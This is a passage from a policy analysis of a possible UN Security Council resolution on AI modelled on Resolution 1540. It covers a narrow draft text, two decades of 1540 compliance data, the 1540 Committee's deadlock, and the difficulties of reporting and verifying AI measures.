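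The fourth paragraph offers assurances to the governments with vetoes. The United States gets those on standards and licences, and China gets the one on peaceful cooperation. The closing phrase about a cover for proliferation comes from Resolution 1540 and ensures that the assurance to China does not protect a weapons programme. China might also ask for a sentence against export restrictions. Sponsors should refuse, because the United States would probably veto a resolution that included it. The word "Decides" places these assurances among the binding paragraphs, where the Council also put the clause protecting existing treaties in 2004.

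The draft creates no committee and gives the 1540 Committee no new task, since the Council has already asked it to follow how non-state actors use new technology. It mentions no company, incident or sanctions list. If talks on a separate resolution stalled, sponsors could move the first and third paragraphs into the resolution that may follow the 2027 review, which would leave out only the new offence.

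China could vote for this text. Russia and the United States could each abstain without contradicting much of what they have said, although Russia would have to drop its claim that the subject is premature. This text therefore has a better chance of passing than any text on frontier developers, but its adoption is still uncertain because neither Russia nor the United States has so far been willing to let the Council make any binding rules on AI.

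### Whether a narrow text could grow

People who want the Council to regulate frontier AI could reasonably doubt that this draft would achieve much. It leaves developers free to train any model, skip safety tests, store the weights carelessly and leave accidents unreported. It would have made no difference to the intrusions of July 2026, which involved neither terrorists nor weapons of mass destruction. It might even do harm if governments cited it as proof that the Council had dealt with AI.

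Supporters can answer that the Council often begins with a narrow text and builds on it. Counter-terrorism is their best example, since rules that began with terrorist financing in 2001 had expanded to cover air passenger data by 2017. A first AI resolution would establish that the Council can legislate on the subject, and sponsors could return to it after a serious incident.

The history of Resolution 1540 gives this reply much less support. The Council addressed technology again in four resolutions between 2009 and 2022 but imposed no binding duties concerning it, and the core obligations in the first three paragraphs did not change. The counter-terrorism rules grew because new attacks and the rise of Islamic State gave governments reasons to extend them, and because most of the new duties increased governments' powers over people they already feared. Duties on frontier developers would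 need a similar shock, and the companies would oppose them.

A narrow resolution is still worth having if sponsors treat it as a measure against weapons and do not present it as a settlement on AI. They should also ensure that its assurances do not block later resolutions, which is why the fourth paragraph of the draft refers to "this resolution". Opponents of licensing would quote that paragraph in any future debate, but it would not stop the Council from requiring licences in another resolution.

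## What twenty years of Resolution 1540 show about compliance

Any AI resolution would depend on governments to carry it out, as Resolution 1540 has since 2004, so 1540's record is the best guide to how well they would do it. By August 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent the 1540 Committee at least one report, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, a summary of a Council briefing. That is a high number, given that the Council only "called upon" states to report. It has not risen since the committee's 2022 review, which also counted eight states without a report, according to *UNSCR 1540 Compass* (2024), a journal from UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute.

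Many governments reported early and then lost interest. The 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) records that the committee had received 430 reports by April 2016, 331 of them dating from 2004 to 2008. Sixty-three states had sent only one report.

### What states have enacted

The committee keeps a matrix for each state, a table with a field for every element of the resolution. In the 2016 review, a state could have up to 332 measures recorded under paragraphs 2 and 3. The average was 159, up from 134 in 2011 and 93 in 2008. Seventeen states had more than 300, while 110 had 150 or fewer.

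| Duty | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws against non-state actors (paragraph 2) | 61% | 74% | 62% | 66% |
| Accounting for materials and securing them (paragraph 3a and b) | 53% | 40% | 27% | 42% |
| Border and export controls (paragraph 3c and d) | 44% | 44% | 40% | 43% |
| All duties | 51% | 50% | 42% | 48% |

States had done most to meet the obligations they could meet by passing a criminal law, and least to meet those that required keeping inventories and guarding buildings. Compliance was weakest for biological materials. Only 50 states had a legal requirement to protect them physically, and 44 had measures to enforce such a requirement.

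Export controls were also patchy. The committee found laws covering nuclear materials in 137 states and biological materials in 103, but only 83 states had licensing rules for biological exports. Depending on the type of weapon, 70 to 73 states included technology in their controls. That is a poor starting point for AI, because any export controls that covered model weights and technical instructions would cover them as technology.

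The share of possible measures in place varied widely by region. It was 85 per cent in Western European and similar states, 80 per cent in Eastern Europe, 41 per cent in Asia-Pacific, 39 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 28 per cent in Africa. For border and export controls alone, regional shares ranged from 18 to 90 per cent. Africa's overall share rose by ten percentage points in five years, while the committee worked more closely with the African Union.

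According to UNICRI, the 2022 review again found progress, but also shortages of money and technical skill. The number of states with a named contact point for the resolution had grown from 94 to 137. The committee called full implementation a long-term task in 2016 and again in 2022, and its chair said the same in August 2025.

### How the committee works

The 1540 Committee learns about a state mainly from that state's government. The government sends a report, and the committee's group of experts enters the relevant laws in a matrix, along with other official government information it can find. The government then comments on the draft. Once the two sides agree, the committee approves the matrix and publishes it with the state's consent, according to the committee's *1540 Matrices*.

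The committee states that the matrices are "not a tool for measuring compliance". An "X" in a field means that the experts found evidence of a relevant measure, but the committee warns that this does not show the state has fully met the duty. A question mark means that the evidence is incomplete or may not be relevant, and a blank means too little information.

Nobody inspects states' compliance, and the resolution sets no penalty for a state that falls short. The committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Governments may ask others to review their work, as Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan did together in 2017, but few do. The committee also has no method for ranking risks, because in theory every duty carries the same weight. The Stimson Center finds that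 states therefore tend to start with what they already care about or can most easily get help with.

A state that lacks laws, skills or money can ask the committee for help, and the committee looks for a government or organisation willing to provide it. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) identified this matching as a key issue in that year's review. Fourteen states had asked for help since the previous review, and requests drew an average of about three responses each. In a briefing to member states, the 1540 Committee (2016) admitted that its results were not as good as they should be. The UN trust fund could pay for visits and meetings but lacked the money for projects that needed equipment and training.

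Even the contact points can be unresponsive. A 2020 survey described by the Stimson Center reached 105 of them and received 34 replies, and many of the officials were unclear about their role.

### What the figures leave out

The number of measures that the 1540 Committee records for a state can change even when the state's laws do not. Some of the measures it first recorded in 2016 came from laws passed before 2010 that its experts had missed, while other measures disappeared from its records. The number of states recorded as having laws to account for the production of biological materials fell from at least 62 to 52, and the committee attributes the fall in its biological figures to a stricter reading of the laws. The committee also shortened its template in 2017, which makes later totals harder to compare with earlier ones.

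A larger problem is that the totals do not show whether the laws prevented any transfers. They do not count seized shipments, refused licences or convictions, and they could not easily count the most important successes, such as smugglers who gave up because customs had started to check cargo. There has been no terrorist nuclear attack since 2004, but that proves little because there had been none before then either.

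It is also hard to tell which laws states passed because of the resolution. Many implement the chemical and biological weapons treaties, which require their parties to pass overlapping bans anyway.

### A committee without a chair

In November 2022 all fifteen Council members voted to extend the 1540 Committee's mandate for ten years. By August 2025 the committee had failed to agree on a programme of work for the year, and some expert posts were vacant. At that month's briefing the American delegate accused Russia of keeping the experts away from conferences and training, especially events sponsored by Western countries or covering synthetic pathogens and chemical weapons investigations. He accused China of blocking the programme of work by spreading what he called a false narrative about export controls and trade. China took the floor again to reject this.

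Britain, Denmark and Slovenia also complained of obstruction, but the UN summary does not record them naming anyone, so the only evidence against China is its main rival's accusation. The case against Russia is stronger because its delegate defended a narrow role for the committee. According to the United Nations, he told the Council that giving the committee functions of "control and oversight" was unacceptable, and objected that members were artificially introducing subjects such as digital development and information security. Russia would presumably object to AI on the same grounds.

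Other members were more open to it. Algeria said at the same meeting that AI had intensified the threat from non-state actors, and South Korea asked whether the matrix template still suited current technology. In March 2026, according to Xinhua, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, named AI, gene editing and synthetic biology among the technologies that people could misuse for proliferation, and called for global frameworks to regulate them.

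Some of the deadlock had eased by March 2026. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a speech to the Council on 16 March, the British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan welcomed agreement on that year's programme of work and thanked Panama, which chaired the committee in 2025, for producing the committee's first voluntary technical guide on export controls. The Council had asked the committee to consider a guide of this kind about fourteen years earlier, in 2011. MacNaughtan said that "unwarranted objections" were still keeping the experts away from outreach events and stressed the need for a fully staffed group, which suggests that posts were still empty.

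By that time the committee also had no chair. Elected members usually chair the Council's committees, and the chairs are settled as one package that the permanent five must approve, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The 2026 package stalled over the Iran sanctions committee because Russia and China do not accept that those sanctions came back into force in September 2025. The elected members blamed a lack of compromise rather than a lack of practical solutions, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

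In August, the head of Security Council Report told the Council that this was the longest its subsidiary bodies had gone without agreed chairs since the practice began in 1979 (Gungor, 2026, *UN director warns of record institutional impasse in Security Council*). She proposed filling the undisputed posts separately. Each month's Council president had been acting as caretaker since January. The elected members said this arrangement "must not become the new normal" (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint press stakeout on subsidiary bodies by the elected members*). The Council still had no agreed chairs on 20 August.

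A new AI committee would probably join the same package. It could then lose its chair over a dispute about Iran or any other country, even if everyone agreed about AI. A resolution that gave states duties and left the follow-up to existing bodies would avoid this, but no specific body would be responsible for asking states whether they had complied.

### What governments would report about AI

Most governments would have little to report under the full text. A small country with no frontier developer and no large data centre could declare that nobody on its territory trained models above the threshold. It could name the ministry that would receive notice of a new cluster, and cite its laws against stealing model weights or helping someone build a weapon with AI. If those laws existed, one official could draft the report in a few days.

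A committee for frontier AI might not be able to record properly that a state has nothing to regulate. The 1540 matrices use the entry "not applicable" for states that have declared in a legally binding instrument that they do not possess the materials in question. No such instrument exists for compute, so a committee that copied the rule would have to leave those fields blank. These states would then look the same as states that had ignored the resolution.

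The totals for an AI resolution would be even less informative than those for Resolution 1540. Suppose its matrix listed ten measures for each of 193 states, or 1,930 fields in all. The United States and China, which had about nine-tenths of the computing performance that Pilz and colleagues counted in 2025, would account for only 20 of those fields. If those two states took none of the measures and every other state took all of them, the worldwide score would still be 99 per cent.

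The 1540 Committee noticed a milder form of this problem in 2016. One regional group of states had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had four, and groups that used less nuclear energy had fewer measures for protecting nuclear materials. The committee suggested that taking such differences into account might help. It would be essential for a committee on AI, which should publish separate findings on the few states that host frontier developers.

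Those states would also have the most to withhold. The United States or China could send the text of a testing law but withhold the test results, the number of large training runs, the weaknesses in a company's security and any incident it judged minor. Some of this secrecy would be reasonable, since a frank account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. But the committee could not tell whether a state had left something out for security or to avoid scrutiny.

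The 1540 Committee relies on official sources, and under its present working methods experts could not use a company's account unless a government had adopted it. This would be a problem for an AI committee, because much of what the public knows about the intrusions of 2026 comes from the companies involved. The committee would need permission to use evidence from companies and independent researchers, and governments with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse that permission.

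### The experts an AI committee would need

The 1540 group of experts has room for nine people, who mostly read laws on weapons, customs and exports. Several of their skills would carry over to an AI group, which would also need people who can judge the quality of tests for biological or cyber capabilities, estimate the size of a training run from chips and electricity use, and assess how well a developer protects its weights. It would also need someone who understands cloud contracts well enough to see how a customer could hide behind several companies.

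Few governments employ people with these skills, and AI companies can pay them far more than the UN can. Experts on loan from the companies would know the technology best but would be helping to judge their employers. Council members would also argue over the experts' nationalities, because the obvious candidates would be American and Chinese, and neither government would welcome the other's specialists.

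The committee could rely on national testing institutes or the UN's scientific panel for technical judgement. Russia and China would accept the panel more readily than the United States would. With either source, the committee would still need someone on its own staff who could tell a good test report from a bad one.

### Whether anyone would notice a breach

Self-reporting is quite good at revealing that a state has no law, since governments publish their laws and experts can look for them, but it is worse at revealing that a law isn't enforced. A false report could go unnoticed for years, and so could a developer that deceives its own government. For example, a state could truthfully report that it required safety tests while a company on its territory falsified the results.

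Treaty bodies that inspect have a better chance of catching a false declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to count nuclear material, compare it with the operator's records, and check seals and cameras. In 1992 its samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When North Korea refused further access, the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council.

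Inspectors can miss violations too. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme while the IAEA was regularly checking its declared nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but no government is known to have done so.

An inspector could count the chips in a data centre, but would need logs, code and perhaps the model itself to find out what the owner had trained on them. Companies would resist giving inspectors this access, and so would their governments, which have not had to accept any inspections under Resolution 1540.

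An easier check is to compare two governments' reports of the same event. If an AI agent enters a foreign network, the victim's government can report it even when the developer's government does not, as Australia's prime minister did over the health database. The committee could then ask why only one government had reported it. It could also compare records of large chip sales, which both the seller's and the buyer's governments should know about. These checks depend on something crossing a border, so they would not reveal that a company had skipped its tests at home, where the danger would begin.

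### Closed havens or paperwork

Supporters of universal laws argue that smugglers look for the country with the weakest rules. The Khan network had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. Malaysia passed a strategic trade law in 2010, although the United States had also been pressing for one. Mihnea Motoc, the Romanian ambassador who first chaired the 1540 Committee, told UNICRI that the resolution gave states a legal basis to prosecute proliferators and considerably improved their record. The number of states that prohibit non-state actors from using biological weapons rose from 115 in 2011 to 152 in 2016.

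Sceptics can reply that after twelve years the committee had recorded less than half of the possible measures, and that each entry showed only that some relevant text existed. The poorest states had few officials to spare, and those officials had spent time on reports about materials their countries did not possess.

The 2016 figures allow a rough test of what the resolution achieves by itself, because only some of its duties overlap with a treaty. In that year, 161 states had outlawed private manufacture of chemical weapons, which the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of its parties, but only 106 had outlawed transport, which it does not require. No treaty requires laws on the means of delivering nuclear weapons, and 41 states had such laws, one more than in 2011.

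Financing shows the same pattern. The number of states with laws against financing nuclear proliferation rose from 124 to 158 in those five years. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' controls and publicly lists countries whose controls are weak, was also pressing states to act against proliferation financing. States seem most likely to carry out a Council duty when another institution also expects it of them.

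Laws against transporting chemical weapons are the one exception. The number of states with such laws more than doubled, from 50 to 106, and no treaty explains the increase. Better record-keeping may account for part of it, but the resolution probably contributed too.

An AI resolution would have no treaty behind it and no equivalent of the Task Force. Governments in the European Union could point to the AI Act and would probably file the fullest reports, as they do now. If the rest behaved as they did after 2004, about 160 states would report within five years, many of them only briefly, and far fewer would have working systems for testing models or checking cloud customers. The American and Chinese reports would depend on what those governments had already decided to do at home.

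Even laws that are rarely enforced could help against theft and misuse. A thief can run a stolen model almost anywhere, so a country that does not outlaw trade in stolen weights could become a haven. Countries also usually extradite suspects only for acts that are crimes in both places, so a law that had gone unused for years would let a court extradite a broker of stolen weights.

Universal laws would add less for training at present, because few countries have a site that could host the 29,000 chips in the earlier example. A developer trying to escape American rules would need one of those countries to accept it, enough electricity, and a supply of chips that the US government could cut off. Strict rules in the few possible host countries would do more to prevent such a move than 180 reports from other countries.
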